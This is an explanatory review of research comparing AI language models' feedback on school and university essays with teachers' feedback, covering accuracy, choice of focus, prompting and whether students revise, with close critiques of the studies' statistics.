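For strong writers, the main problem was accuracy. ChatGPT's average accuracy score fell from 4.42 on weak essays to 3.31 on strong ones, while the teachers' fell only from 4.75 to 4.41. Under the scoring guide, a score of 3 or lower means that at least one piece of feedback was clearly wrong. For ChatGPT to average 3.31, between 23 and 84 percent of its scores must have been 3 or lower. The teachers could have averaged 4.41 without a single clear error.

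The likely reason is that ChatGPT had to make two or three suggestions for every essay, and a strong essay has fewer real faults. A model can then end up telling students to add things they have already written. According to The Hechinger Report, the teachers were also better at pushing strong writers a little further, for example by suggesting that they answer a counterargument. Steiss and colleagues think better instructions probably wouldn't have fixed the accuracy problem, though a better model might.

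With weak writers, the teachers did best at choosing what the student should work on next, averaging 4.44 against ChatGPT's 2.98. The scoring guide's example of a poor choice is advising a student to address a counterargument when the essay has no clear claim to argue against. ChatGPT also gave weak writers less clear directions than the teachers did, and its tone was less supportive with them than with other students. Steiss and colleagues think better instructions to ChatGPT could help with all three problems.

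The study found no statistically significant difference in the quality of feedback on writing by English learners, former English learners and other fluent speakers, whether the feedback came from the teachers or ChatGPT. That is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show that the groups fared equally. As *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* explains, a result can be non-significant because the difference is small or because the study is too small to detect it.

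The groups in this comparison were small. When scores have a standard deviation of about 1, a comparison of 50 students with 100 has a standard error of √(1/50 + 1/100) ≈ 0.17. A gap would have to reach about 0.34 to count as significant, and more after the researchers' correction for comparing several groups. A gap of 0.26, the size of the one between the teachers and ChatGPT on tone, would probably have gone undetected. The raters judged the comments themselves, so the result also doesn't show whether an English learner would have understood them.

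### Two essays about the bus boycott

Steiss and colleagues print two essays with both sets of comments. In the first, the student argues that the boycott worked because most passengers were African American and the company lost revenue when they stopped riding. The student also credits strong leadership and mentions that ministers called on their communities to join and that the NAACP, the civil rights organization, sued the city.

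The teacher praised the claim about revenue and asked for evidence from the sources to support it. ChatGPT praised the same claim and suggested finding out how much the company lost, a more specific request. But it also told the student to describe specific actions by the leaders and organizations, which the essay had already done. Jill Barshay, who wrote The Hechinger Report's article, found the teacher's comment too generic, and the teacher didn't mention that the student had quoted a source later in the essay. The raters scored the teacher one point higher on accuracy, tone and the link to the rubric. A busy teacher might reasonably have sent either comment.

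The second pair is more worrying. The student wrote that the boycott succeeded because Rosa Parks handed out flyers asking Black passengers to stop riding the buses, which left the bus company short of money. The teacher called the claim interesting, asked whether Parks had really handed out the flyers, and sent the student back to the source, adding "I think it was Jo Ann Robinson and her students". The teacher also gave a sentence starter for adding evidence from the timeline.

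The teacher was right. The Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media's *Why did the boycott of Montgomery's buses succeed?* reprints part of Robinson's memoir. Robinson, who taught English at Alabama State College, drafted the message herself and went to the copy room there in the middle of the night with a colleague and two students. By 4 a.m. they had printed, cut and bundled the leaflets. Later that day she and her helpers delivered tens of thousands to schools, shops, beauty parlors and elsewhere in the city.

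ChatGPT had the sources too, but it accepted the mistake. It told the student to explain what was on the flyers and how they had helped. A student who followed that advice would have written more about Parks's flyers and made the error worse. ChatGPT also contradicted itself. It praised the student for naming some key factors in the boycott's success, then said that Parks's refusal to give up her seat wasn't the only reason and asked for others, although the student had already given another.

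The raters scored ChatGPT one point lower than the teacher on every criterion except the choice of the most important issue. On accuracy, the scores differed by only one point even though the teacher's comment caught a false claim and ChatGPT's built on it, so the average gap of 0.55 looks less trivial.

Steiss and colleagues say ChatGPT made the mistake because it doesn't really understand text and relies on a predictive algorithm. That description would also fit newer models, so a school can't use it to judge whether those models would make the same mistake.

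### Good enough for early drafts?

Steiss and colleagues conclude that the gap is small enough for ChatGPT to be useful on rough drafts, with a teacher commenting on a later or final version. The best argument for this is that most early drafts get no comments. The history teachers in the larger project reported no training in giving feedback on writing, and many said they wouldn't have had time to write the comments their students received.

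The human evaluators were also unusually strong. Steve Graham, one of the researchers, said in Tech & Learning's *Scientists Compared ChatGPT Writing Assessments to Human Assessments. Here’s What They Found* that they represented "a very good-case scenario", and that ChatGPT might do better against a random group of teachers. But he also said the instructions for ChatGPT were stronger than classroom teachers could be expected to write. The study didn't test ordinary teachers or ordinary prompts, so the gap with both could be wider or narrower.

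The study didn't test early drafts either. ChatGPT commented on essays that students had finished, and in both printed examples the teacher's advice begins with "Next time". A rough draft is probably more like the weak essays, which may lack a claim or any evidence. ChatGPT was most accurate on those essays, but it was also 1.46 points behind the teachers in choosing what to work on. A teacher who reads the next version can correct bad advice, but by then the student has used a revision on the wrong thing.

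Steiss and colleagues suggest that the difference between a 3 and a 4 may not matter in some classrooms. In their scoring guide, a 4 for choosing the most important issue means that most of the feedback is reasonable to work on next. A 3 means an even mix of essential and nonessential advice, some of it too advanced for the student. They point out that students can ignore the extra advice. A confident 17-year-old might do that, but an 11-year-old who struggles with writing has no way of knowing which half to ignore. To show that the gap is too small to matter, Steiss and colleagues would have needed to decide in advance how large a gap would matter and then test whether the real one was smaller, which they didn't do.

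In another study, *Comparing generative AI and expert feedback to students’ writing* (Jansen, Höft and colleagues, 2024), 89 student teachers judged comments without being told the source. They found GPT-3.5's comments useful for revision on 59 percent of the texts.

More importantly, no student in the study revised anything in response to ChatGPT's comments. Steiss and colleagues say that the effect on students' motivation, confidence and writing would be a better measure than ratings. *Using LLMs to bring evidence-based feedback into the classroom*, the trial with 459 tenth-graders mentioned earlier, did have students revise using feedback from GPT-3.5, but no group received a teacher's comments, so it can't show how much a student loses by getting ChatGPT's instead.

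Ratings of quality may still help predict whether feedback gets used. In an experiment by Jacobsen and colleagues, 273 trainee teachers revised a learning goal for a maths lesson after reading one piece of feedback. Only the quality of the feedback was significantly associated with whether they used it, and their beliefs about who had written it were not. If school students behave the same way, a real gap in quality between AI and teachers' feedback would carry over into their revisions.

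The study also couldn't measure what teachers lose when they stop reading early drafts. A teacher who sees run-on sentences in half the class's drafts can plan a lesson on them. If ChatGPT comments on the drafts instead, the teacher may never find out that the class needs that lesson.

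## What newer models' comments do well and badly

GPT-3.5 was weakest at choosing what a student should work on next, and it sometimes made mistakes about the essay or the history. Researchers have since compared newer models with teachers. The most recent models in the published comparisons seem to be GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.5 Flash and others of about that age, not the newest ones, such as GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4.

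*LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (Tan, Nam and colleagues, 2026) compared six models' comments on school essays with experienced teachers' comments. Liu and colleagues made a similar comparison using older teenagers' essays, and *Boundary Conditions for LLM-Generated Feedback in Primary Writing* (Zhang, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) made one using 10-year-olds' work. *Scalable Argumentative Writing Support* (Buddarapu, Babalola and Lynch, 2026) tested models small enough to run on a school's own hardware, which would keep students' essays away from outside companies. Almousa and colleagues' study and *SEFORA* used essays by first-year university students, but they measured things that nobody seems to have measured in schools.

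| Study | Models | Writing | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.5 Flash, two Llama and two Qwen models | 448 essays, ages about 11 to 18 | 61 English teachers with 8 years' experience on average |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-Next 80B | 69 argument essays, ages 17 to 18 | 14 trained writing instructors |
| Zhang, Hoang and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 version | 56 stories and persuasive pieces, ages 10 to 11 | Tutors at an Australian online tutoring company |
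| Buddarapu and colleagues | Six small open models | 1,000 argument essays, ages about 11 to 18 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no teachers |
| Almousa and colleagues | Gemini 2 Flash and five others | University essays | The students' instructors |
| *SEFORA* | GPT-5.1 and four others | University essays | The students' instructors |

### Higher ratings, longer comments

Two college English instructors rated 105 of the comments that Liu and colleagues had collected, without knowing who wrote them. They preferred the models' comments on everything except tone. These are the averages out of 5 for comments on particular sentences:

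| Criterion | Instructors | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Refers to something specific | 1.96 | 3.80 |
| Gives the student something to do | 2.21 | 3.61 |
| Accurate about the essay | 3.71 | 4.35 |
| Clear | 2.85 | 3.42 |
| Relevant | 3.93 | 4.35 |
| Tone | 3.35 | 3.17 |

In the study by Steiss and colleagues, the teachers' feedback had scored higher, at 4.0 to ChatGPT's 3.6. Better models are probably part of the reason for the reversal, but Steiss's teachers also had a three-hour training session for the study, while these instructors had 20 to 30 minutes. The newer ratings are also weak evidence, because they cover only five essays and the two raters' agreement was only fair (a weighted kappa of about 0.35).

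To see how much of that lead came from the models' longer comments, the researchers fitted a line relating ratings to word count and estimated what the models and the instructors would each have scored at 64 words, the overall average. The models' lead fell from 1.85 points to 0.45 on specificity, and from 1.40 to 0.42 on giving the student something to do. Instructors seem to have seldom written as many as 64 words, so the adjusted figures are partly guesswork.

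Students may not read all of this feedback. Based on the number and average length of the comments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about 735 words per essay and GPT-5.2 about 640, while each instructor wrote about 190. The essays themselves averaged 423 words. The models' comments were also harder to read, at a college level even though the students were still in school. A standard formula based on sentence and word length gave them a US grade level of 14.4, compared with 8.5 for the instructors' comments.

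### Grammar and structure

*From Sentence-Corrections to Deeper Dialogue* (Mah, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared LLM comments with those of 12 expert teachers. The models mostly corrected individual sentences and treated students as novices who needed correcting. The teachers also commented on larger parts of the piece and treated students as writers with decisions to make. This was a qualitative study of a few highly skilled teachers, so it's a better guide to what good feedback can be than to what most students get.

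Tan and colleagues measured the difference. They sorted 3,021 comments from teachers and a large set from models by the work each left to the student and how it was phrased. A comment could belong to several categories.

| Kind of comment | Example | Teachers | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical fix | "Fix the spelling of 'necessary.'" | 48% | 73% |
| Request for more text | "Consider adding more detail here." | 18% | 28% |
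| Direct correction | "Change 'their' to 'there.'" | 25% | 56% |

Mechanical comments were the most common kind teachers wrote, and the models wrote even more of them, which left less room for other feedback. The researchers had already removed inaccurate or irrelevant comments, so the ones in the table are accurate and relevant. But even a correct spelling correction may be a waste of time on a first draft, because the student might cut the sentence.

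The models don't have to behave this way. Liu and colleagues required both models and instructors to attach each comment to a part of the argument, such as a claim or a counterclaim, with no category for spelling. The two groups then divided their comments in much the same way, each with about 40 percent on claims. Tan and colleagues had asked only for comments to help the student revise. A teacher who wants comments on the argument should therefore ask for them, and should probably tell the model to ignore spelling until the last draft.

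Comments on structure beyond the sentence are harder to find in these studies. An invented example is "Your strongest reason comes last. What would happen if you opened with it?" The English specialists who worked with Zhang, Hoang and colleagues thought GPT-4 Turbo suited a quick first pass on routine structure and surface errors. They also noted clear, simple language 16 times in its comments and 5 times in those of the tutors, who used words like "denote" with 10-year-olds. The researchers had given the model sample comments written for this age group, which suggests that the college-level prose in the other study could be fixed.

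### Use of evidence

Here is how three models responded to the same essay in the tests by Buddarapu and colleagues:

- Claude 3.5 Sonnet advised the student to "cite one specific local park mentioned in your town's budget".
- Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft, wrote "add more evidence to support claims about the environment".
- Gemma-2B, a smaller one from Google, wrote "Try to write more sentences and check your spelling next time."

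Only the first comment shows the student what sort of evidence to look for. But the student needs the town's budget to follow it, and one who doesn't have it might be tempted to make up a park. A specific comment can therefore be less useful than it looks if the model doesn't know what the student has read.

The researchers report that the small models reached 68 to 78 percent of the larger models' quality. Those figures match Phi-4-mini's scores divided by Claude 3.5 Sonnet's: 3.37 against 4.97 for giving the student something to do, and 3.89 against 4.98 for specificity. But the scale starts at 1, so even the worst possible score would come out at 20 percent. If 1 is subtracted from each score, Phi-4-mini's are about 60 percent of Claude's on the first criterion and 73 percent on the second. A bigger problem is that another model, GPT-4o, gave the scores, and no teacher checked them. Chu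 and colleagues note that LLM judges have shown only limited agreement with human experts. The three comments above are better evidence than the percentages, and I doubt many teachers would want the second or third sent to a class.

Larger recent models do well at commenting on evidence. In the essays that Liu and colleagues used, about 20 percent of the models' comments on particular sentences were about evidence, compared with 18 percent of the instructors'. Raters also found the models' comments overall far more specific than the instructors'.

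### Factual errors in the essay

None of these studies measured how often a model catches a false statement in a student's essay. The accuracy ratings above measure only whether the comment describes the essay correctly. A comment could score 5 for accuracy by correctly noting that the paragraph on Rosa Parks's flyers needs a date, yet not mention the mistake about who handed them out.

In that case, the student needs a comment like this invented one: "You write that Rosa Parks handed out the flyers. Look again at the source about them. Who does it say made them?" GPT-3.5 failed to do this in the example that Steiss and colleagues printed. Newer models are much better at most tasks that involve close reading, and I'd guess that they would usually catch this error if they had the source.

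In the study by Zhang, Hoang and colleagues, specialists noted specific but wrong advice nine times in GPT-4 Turbo's comments and once in the tutors'. Some of this advice told students to fix problems that weren't there. The specialists thought such advice especially risky because a child is more likely to believe a comment that sounds precise. At university level, the University of Michigan's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can't replace them* (2026) reports that teaching assistants agreed with about 88 percent of an AI system's judgments on students' work and edited the rest.

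A school can test this in an afternoon by taking some old essays with sources, changing one fact in each, asking the model for comments in the usual way, and counting how many of the errors it catches. Including a few unchanged essays would help show whether the model reports errors that don't exist, as it may when told to look for them. The number of essays matters. If the model catches 10 out of 10 errors, its true rate could still plausibly be as low as 74 percent, since a model with that rate has a 5 percent chance of catching ten in a row (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). Catching 30 out of 30 would raise that lower limit to about 90 percent.

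### Choosing the one thing to fix next

Almousa and colleagues print two comments on a university student's paragraph about the shows and songs she shares with her twin. The teacher asked for a central idea, while Mistral 7B, a small model, suggested "more specific details and personal examples", which seems like very bad advice for that paragraph.

Better models make subtler versions of this mistake. *SEFORA* asked GPT-5.1 for the single most important point about each paragraph and compared it with what the instructor had written. The F1 score was 0.32, and none of the 74 combinations of model and instructions scored above 0.4.

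A second instructor might not have matched the first very closely either. Liu and colleagues compared pairs of comments on the same essay and found that the two comments marked overlapping sentences in 17.0 percent of pairs from two instructors and 18.0 percent of pairs from an instructor and a model. Each commenter also ranked their three most urgent comments. Where two comments overlapped and both had a rank, the ranks matched 38.5 percent of the time, compared with about 33 percent by guessing.

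So a model that disagrees with a student's teacher about what matters most isn't necessarily wrong. But experts who disagree about the best choice can still recognize a bad one, which may be why the raters in the study by Steiss and colleagues found such a clear gap on this criterion when they compared comments directly. *Help Me Write a Story* (Rashkin, Clark and colleagues, 2025) found that models' comments on short stories were specific and mostly correct, yet Almousa and colleagues cite it as evidence that models are limited at spotting what is wrong with a piece.

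The primary-school comparison points the same way, a little weakly. Specialists rated the tutors' comments 0.43 points more helpful than GPT-4 Turbo's, which was the largest gap on any criterion and an effect size of 0.35. They noted that GPT-4 Turbo had missed an important need or stuck to technical edits ten times, against three for the tutors. The abstract of the paper says the tutors had a clear advantage in helpfulness and specificity, but no difference was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing six criteria. The arithmetic shows how close it was:

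*t* = 0.35 × √56 ≈ 2.6

Before correction, a *t* of 2.6 from 56 pieces of writing corresponds to a probability of about 0.011 if there were no real difference. The correction multiplies the smallest of the six probabilities by six, which gives 0.07, just over the usual limit of 0.05. I think the gap in helpfulness is probably real. The advantage in specificity is more doubtful, since the specialists noted generic comments 24 times for the tutors and 12 times for the model. The specialists also came from the tutoring company, and only one of them rated each piece.

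#### Adapting to the draft and the student

A good teacher changes what they comment on as a piece develops. Almousa and colleagues tested whether models do the same, using a dataset they call FEED-TYPE. The models received the whole essay, the rubric, the draft number and, for later drafts, the earlier feedback. These are the shares of comments, in percent, on first, revised and final drafts in a composition course taught by one instructor:

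| Type of comment | Instructor | Gemini 2 Flash | Mistral 24B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add more detail | 24 / 8 / 1 | 53 / 65 / 47 | 11 / 34 / 14 |
| Mistakes | 11 / 24 / 3 | 27 / 12 / 34 | 40 / 25 / 38 |
| Praise | 27 / 38 / 85 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |

The instructor asked for detail early, turned to mistakes in the revision, and mostly praised the final version. The instructor's share of comments changed significantly for five of the seven types at each stage. Mistral 24B came closest among the models, with three at each stage. But the test detects only that a share changed, not the direction, and five of Mistral's six changes went the opposite way from the instructor's. It asked for more detail in the revision, when the instructor had stopped asking for it. The researchers call Mistral's pattern the closest to the teacher's, which I think is too generous.

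The instructor also commented differently depending on students' grades. Praise made up 42 percent of comments to the stronger half of students and 27 percent to the weaker half, while comments on the requirements of the task made up 18 and 30 percent. No model differed significantly between the two halves on more than one type of comment. This comparison isn't quite fair, because the instructor's view of a student could shape both the comments and the grade.

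Telling the model more about the student has risks. Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) found in *Marked Pedagogies* that models gave some groups of students more praise and less criticism.

### Questions that leave the thinking to the student

Tan and colleagues give examples of comments that hand the decision back to the writer:

- "What can we infer about her feelings from this quote?"
- "This seems to contradict your earlier point. How can both be true?"

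Open questions made up less than 5 percent of the models' comments, and 73 percent of their comments contained a command, compared with 47 percent of the teachers'. The models also wrote longer replacement sentences for students than teachers did. When a comment supplies a sentence such as "One good thing about driverless cars is that they could help elderly people", the student doesn't have to work it out, even if the draft improves.

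In the study by Liu and colleagues, instructors asked 0.85 questions per 100 words and models asked 0.23. The gap per comment is smaller, roughly 0.3 questions against 0.2, because the models wrote much longer comments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 0.62 questions per 100 words in comments averaging 101 words, so it probably asked more questions per comment than the instructors did. A school's choice of model may affect how many questions students are asked as much as whether it uses a model at all.

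More questions don't always make comments better. Tan and colleagues trained two small models on the teachers' comments, hoping for more variety, and 41.5 percent of the models' comments contained questions, compared with 27 percent of the teachers'. Many used stock phrases such as "Why is this relevant?", and a quarter of all the models' comments failed a basic check for accuracy and relevance. "Where is the evidence?" is also a poor question. Good questions name something in the student's own text and leave one step for the student to take. A struggling 8-year-old may need that step made very small, or shown first.

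### How far better instructions help

The best evidence on prompting, which means writing the instructions that a model receives, comes from the university essays in *SEFORA*. These are GPT-5.1's F1 scores when the researchers changed one thing at a time:

| Instructions | F1 |
|---|---|
| One point only, with the rubric and a list of comment types | 0.316 |
| The same, plus five sample comments | 0.307 |
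| The same, without the list of types | 0.296 |
| The same, without the rubric | 0.288 |
| No limit on the number of points | 0.136 |

Asking the model for only one point, which a teacher can do in five words, made by far the biggest difference. Without a limit, the model makes many points that the instructor wouldn't have made and matches few more of the instructor's own.

Giving the models a rubric helped GPT-5.1 slightly but made almost no difference on average. The paper suggests this is because the students had mostly done what the assignment required, and the instructors commented on how well they had done it. I suspect school students go off task more often, and a rubric also gives the model the words their class has been using, so it is still worth pasting in.

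Giving models sample comments raised their scores by about 0.017 on average, though GPT-5.1's score fell slightly. Giving them a list of comment types raised scores by about 0.035 when they also had the rubric. But when Almousa and colleagues gave six models a similar list, five of them produced a mix of comments less like the instructors' than before. The list may help a model find the right point in a given paragraph but not judge how often each type of comment is needed.

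**Sources** should help a model check facts and recommend evidence the student has, but none of these studies compared comments with and without them. Having sources doesn't guarantee that a model will do this, as the example of GPT-3.5 and the flyers shows.

**Stepwise reasoning** means telling the model to work through the essay in stages before it comments. In *Generative AI offers more but students revise less* (2026), a study of argument essays in higher education, feedback produced this way was rated higher than feedback from plain instructions or from a teacher, but the students who got it didn't revise more. A small test in *SEFORA* suggests the technique adds little when the instructions are already good. Many current models reason in steps without being told, so the instruction probably matters less than it used to.

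Asking models for varied comments does little to change the kind of feedback they give. When Tan and colleagues had models write 20 different comments at a time, the vocabulary grew, but mechanical fixes fell by only 9 percent and commands by 8 percent. Teachers want different things from a comment. Those in Cavalcanti and colleagues' study couldn't agree on which of three prompts was best, so if a department shares one prompt, some members will probably dislike it.

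Putting the better-supported pieces together, a history teacher might write:

> Here are the question, the rubric, the four sources and a draft by a 12-year-old. Check the facts in the draft against the sources. If there is a serious factual error, correct it. Otherwise, choose the one change that would most improve the argument. Quote the sentence you mean. Write no more than 40 words, in language a 12-year-old can read easily. Ask a question the student can answer from the sources. Don't correct spelling, and don't write any sentences for the student.

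Nobody has tested this exact wording. Good evidence supports the limit on points, but the rest is mostly common sense. Trying it on ten old essays would be enough to show whether it goes badly wrong.

### Failures that newer models may have outgrown

Some of the worst results come from models that few schools would choose today. GPT-3.5 missed the false claim about Rosa Parks, and a version of GPT-4 Turbo released in April 2024 gave the specific but wrong advice to 10-year-olds. The failure to change focus between drafts has been measured only in one instructor's course, on Gemini 2 Flash and older or smaller models. The very generic comments on evidence came from models with a few billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), and newer models of that size may well do better.

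Other failures showed up in GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.2, which make too many points unless told not to, write more than many students will read, and often pick a different point from the one the instructor chose. The preference for mechanical corrections is less certain, because the 73 percent figure appears to combine GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash with four other models, two of them small and fairly old.

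A newer model could fix any of these problems, or none of them. Raters marked down GPT-3.5's comments for "fluff", and GPT-5.2 still wrote too much, so I'd be surprised if that problem had gone away by itself. It's also the easiest to check, since a teacher only has to look at how long the comments are.

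## Whether students write better after AI feedback

Raters can rate a comment highly even if no student uses it, so the most useful studies for a school are those in which students received comments and then wrote something.

The student who wrote that the bus company lost money gave no evidence for it, and the AI feedback was to find a fact in the timeline that shows the loss. She might add the fact and improve the paragraph. A month later, she might write about the grape strike without any comments and put evidence after her first reason because she has learned that readers want it. Or she might glance at the comment and hand in the paragraph unchanged.

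Researchers can measure the effect of feedback by scoring the revised draft, testing for transfer (improvement in a new piece written without help), or recording uptake (whether and how the student uses the comments). These are separate measures, and their results may differ.

What the other students in the study received matters too, since beating no comments isn't the same as matching a teacher.

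### AI comments against no comments

The clearest school trial is reported in *Using LLMs to bring evidence-based feedback into the classroom*. Jennifer Meyer and other researchers in Germany had 459 tenth-graders in academic-track schools write an argument essay in English, which they were learning as a foreign language. The researchers randomly assigned the students to revise with comments from GPT-3.5 or with only a general instruction to revise. A program trained on essays that experts had rated then scored the writing, and its scores agreed well with the experts' ratings (weighted kappa of 0.76).

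The comments improved the revisions only slightly, by 0.19 standard deviations. On essays marked out of 20 with a standard deviation of 2.5 marks, that is about half a mark, and the average student with comments would score higher than about 58 percent of the students without. Graham and other researchers put the effect of feedback on writing in grades 6 to 12 at 0.30 to 0.34, so GPT-3.5's comments may have helped a bit more than half as much as feedback usually does, although the studies differ too much for an exact comparison. The control students also reread and revised their essays, so the 0.19 is the improvement from the comments beyond that from rereading and revising alone.

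The comments had a larger effect on how students felt. Those who received them reported more motivation for future writing tasks (0.36) and more positive emotions (0.34). That isn't very surprising, since the other group had just finished an essay and was only told to revise it.

GPT-3.5 is now outdated, but its positive effect seems to hold elsewhere. *Democratizing Writing Support with AI* (Bühler, Bueno and Kasneci) describes a trial with 1,102 university students in Hong Kong in which ChatGPT's comments also improved essays more than no comments did. A newer model might have an effect larger than 0.19 on school students' writing, but better comments don't always lead to better revisions.

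### AI comments against a teacher's

Few studies compare how a model's feedback and a teacher's affect school students' writing, and those studies are small. *Human vs. Machine Feedback* (Gok Acan and Liman Kaban, 2026) followed 53 fifth-graders, aged about 10, who were beginners in English at a state school in Istanbul. They were in three classes with the same English teacher. One class received the teacher's comments, and the other two received comments from GPT-4, which was instructed to use very simple English, encouragement and emojis. Every week for six weeks, the pupils wrote a short text, got comments and revised it. The researchers then tested whether each group's scores had risen between the first version and the second.

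The table gives each week's p-value, the probability of a change at least that large if the comments and the revising had made no difference. Researchers usually count a result as significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

| Week | Teacher's comments | GPT-4's comments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.136 |
| 2 | 0.203 | 0.043 |
| 3 | 0.015 | 0.017 |
| 4 | 0.023 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 0.023 | 0.304 |
| 6 | 0.489 | 0.011 |

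The abstract describes the teacher's feedback as producing more consistent gains, but each group improved significantly in four weeks out of six. The discussion goes on to suggest that the two kinds of feedback work through partly different processes, because they succeeded in different weeks. That reads too much into the table. A significant gain in one group and a non-significant gain in the other don't add up to a significant difference between them. In week 1, the teacher's class gained 2.19 points out of 15 on average and the GPT-4 classes gained 0.90. The standard errors were 0.748 and 0.589, so:

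*t* = (2.19 − 0.90) / √(0.748² + 0.589²) ≈ 1.35

A statistically significant difference would need a *t* of about 2, so chance could easily explain the gap even in the week that looks best for the teacher.

The study has other weaknesses. The researchers couldn't assign pupils at random, and only 14 to 19 pupils in the teacher's class had usable scores in any week. The teacher and GPT-4 also scored the drafts they had commented on, although two other raters agreed well when they scored the writing (kappa of 0.82). The study does show that 10-year-olds can revise successfully with a model's comments if somebody adapts the language to their level. In a pilot, GPT-4's comments had been too complex for them.

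At the end, 45 of the pupils compared a teacher's comments with GPT-4's on the same assignment, without being told who wrote which. The teacher's comments were preferred by 24 pupils and GPT-4's by 21, a difference that could easily be due to chance. According to the abstract, pupils found the teacher's feedback more personal and easier to trust, but the reasons they gave most often for choosing it were that the English was simpler, the comments were shorter and the mistakes were easier to see. One pupil said they would need a dictionary to understand GPT-4's comment. Those who chose GPT-4 liked its fuller explanations, corrected sentences and emojis.

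Another Turkish study, *AI-Assisted Writing Feedback for Enhancing Secondary Students' Writing Skills*, gave some of its 60 high-school students an AI writing assistant and the rest ordinary teacher feedback. After eight weeks, the AI group's test scores had improved significantly more. This is encouraging, partly because the final test was a separate piece of writing. But if the groups were of equal size, the gap would have to be at least about 0.5 standard deviations to count as significant in a simple comparison. That's more than feedback of any kind usually adds over no feedback in these grades. The assistant may have been unusually good, the teacher's comments may have been rare or late, or the result may have been luck, since the study was small.

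University students have taken part in more of these comparisons, with mixed results. Bühler and colleagues describe a six-week study of English learners at university in which GPT-4 and a trained human tutor produced similar gains. *Teacher peer or AI* (Weidlich, 2025) compared feedback from teachers, classmates and an LLM, and the students who received the LLM's feedback improved least on one measure.

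#### Pooling the comparisons

*How does artificial intelligence compare to human feedback?* (Kaliisa, Misiejuk and colleagues, 2025) is the largest attempt to combine such studies, covering 41 studies with 4,813 students. Eleven of the papers compared students' performance after AI feedback with performance after feedback from a teacher or classmate. The average difference was 0.25 in favor of AI, but it wasn't statistically significant (95 percent confidence interval −0.11 to 0.60).

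The abstract concludes that AI feedback is potentially as effective as human feedback, but the review is weak evidence for a school choosing an LLM today. The researchers searched for studies in January 2024, and only 5 of the 41 studies used generative AI, while 20 used rule-based programs such as Grammarly and Pigai. Of the 33 studies of language and writing, 29 took place in higher education and 3 in schools.

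The studies' results also vary so much that the average means little. Kaliisa and colleagues estimate that a new study like these could find anything from −0.87 (AI feedback far worse) to 1.37 (far better). It is unclear, too, how AI feedback compares with teachers' feedback in particular. In the studies that measured progress from a first test to a second, AI feedback did 0.72 better than teachers' feedback and 0.82 worse than classmates'. Since a positive number means that the AI did better, these figures imply that classmates' feedback helped more than teachers', which is hard to believe. Kaliisa and colleagues interpret them as showing the opposite. Either the signs are wrong or a few unusual studies account for both figures.

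Published research probably overstates the benefits of AI. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning* examined 1,840 effect sizes from 67 meta-analyses of AI in education and found strong evidence of severe publication bias, meaning that studies with impressive results are more likely to be published. This bias may help explain why the earlier meta-analyses of automated writing software that Kaliisa and colleagues cite report average effects of 0.55 and 0.86, while the German trial with 459 students found 0.19.

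### A redraft project with no comparison group

A project in England was much larger but doesn't settle the question. No More Marking's *Is AI feedback true but useless?* reports that nearly 9,000 Year 6 pupils (aged 10 to 11) in 211 schools wrote a creative piece in response to a picture. A couple of weeks later, they received a mix of human and AI feedback and redrafted it. No More Marking scored both versions on the same scale, using comparative judgement with AI help. The average score rose by 8 points, an effect size of about 0.2, and 64 percent of pupils improved their score.

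The company calls this a significant and meaningful improvement, and the writing probably did get better. What the project can't show is how much of the gain came from the feedback, because every pupil received some. Several other things happened between the two versions:

- Pupils had a second go at the same task, which often helps by itself. In the German trial, the control group had this chance too.
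- They had a couple more weeks of ordinary English lessons.
- Their teachers taught lessons around the feedback.
- The schools had chosen to take part. In the previous year's round, about 36,000 pupils took the first assessment and only 3,851 redrafted, which the company puts down to short notice.

The third of these may matter most. No More Marking's *How do students redraft their writing?* describes what Cynthy Tang, a primary teacher, did in that earlier round. Her pupils' reports contained AI comments on three features of their writing, along with multiple-choice questions that the company had written. Tang went through the questions with the whole class. She read out one pupil's comments, had the pupils discuss in pairs how to act on them, and drew up a class list of strategies. She also put the pupils' writing into ChatGPT and asked for five more targets for each pupil. The pupils then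 edited their originals in green pen and wrote out new versions. This sounds like good teaching, but nobody could say how much of any improvement was due to the AI comments.

The figure of 64 percent needs the same caution. The feedback may not have harmed the other 36 percent, whom the company describes as having gone backwards, because no score for a piece of writing is exact. Even if nobody had really changed, about half would have scored higher. If every pupil truly improved by the same 0.2, 36 percent would still score lower if the changes in scores had a standard deviation of about 0.56 (0.2 / 0.36, since 64 percent of a bell curve lies below 0.36). Measurement error alone would cause that much variation if each assessment had a reliability of about 0.84, which would be respectable for a test of writing. (Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences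 between pupils.) The figures are therefore consistent with every pupil improving a little, but also with some improving a lot and others getting worse.

No More Marking acknowledges the main problem in *How do you know your feedback is working?*, saying that the project isn't a gold-standard randomized trial but that the same cycle of writing, feedback and redrafting would work as part of one. Such a trial would be fairly easy to arrange. Half the schools, chosen at random, could receive the reports only after their pupils had redrafted. Every pupil would still receive feedback, and comparing the two groups' redrafts would show what the feedback had added.

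### How many students revise at all

In ordinary lessons, the biggest obstacle may be that students do nothing with the comments. Jansen, Horbach and Meyer (2025), in *Feedback from Generative AI*, analyzed 655 writing tasks that teachers had set on a commercial platform in Germany, each for one class. All 14,236 students, in grades 1 to 12, received comments from an LLM, and about half didn't change a single character. Helm and Hesse (2026), in *Stop perfecting the feedback, start supporting the uptake*, put the number at 6,889 students (48 percent) and add that others made only minor changes.

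The share of students who changed nothing was about the same in every grade and for every type of task. It also didn't depend on the characteristics of the feedback that the researchers measured, so better instructions to the model may not solve the problem. The study had no group with teachers' comments, so it doesn't show that students ignore AI feedback more than teachers' feedback. Jansen and colleagues cite earlier research in which 20 to 71 percent of students made no revisions after feedback. Some of the students who changed nothing may have run out of time or talked about the comments in class instead.

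The gain a school can expect depends on how many students use the feedback. If comments raise the writing of students who use them by 0.30, and half the class ignores them, the class gains 0.15 on average. A study that counts only the students who revised would report 0.30. Jansen and colleagues want researchers to report the percentage of students who engaged with the feedback alongside its effect, and a school running its own trial could easily do the same.

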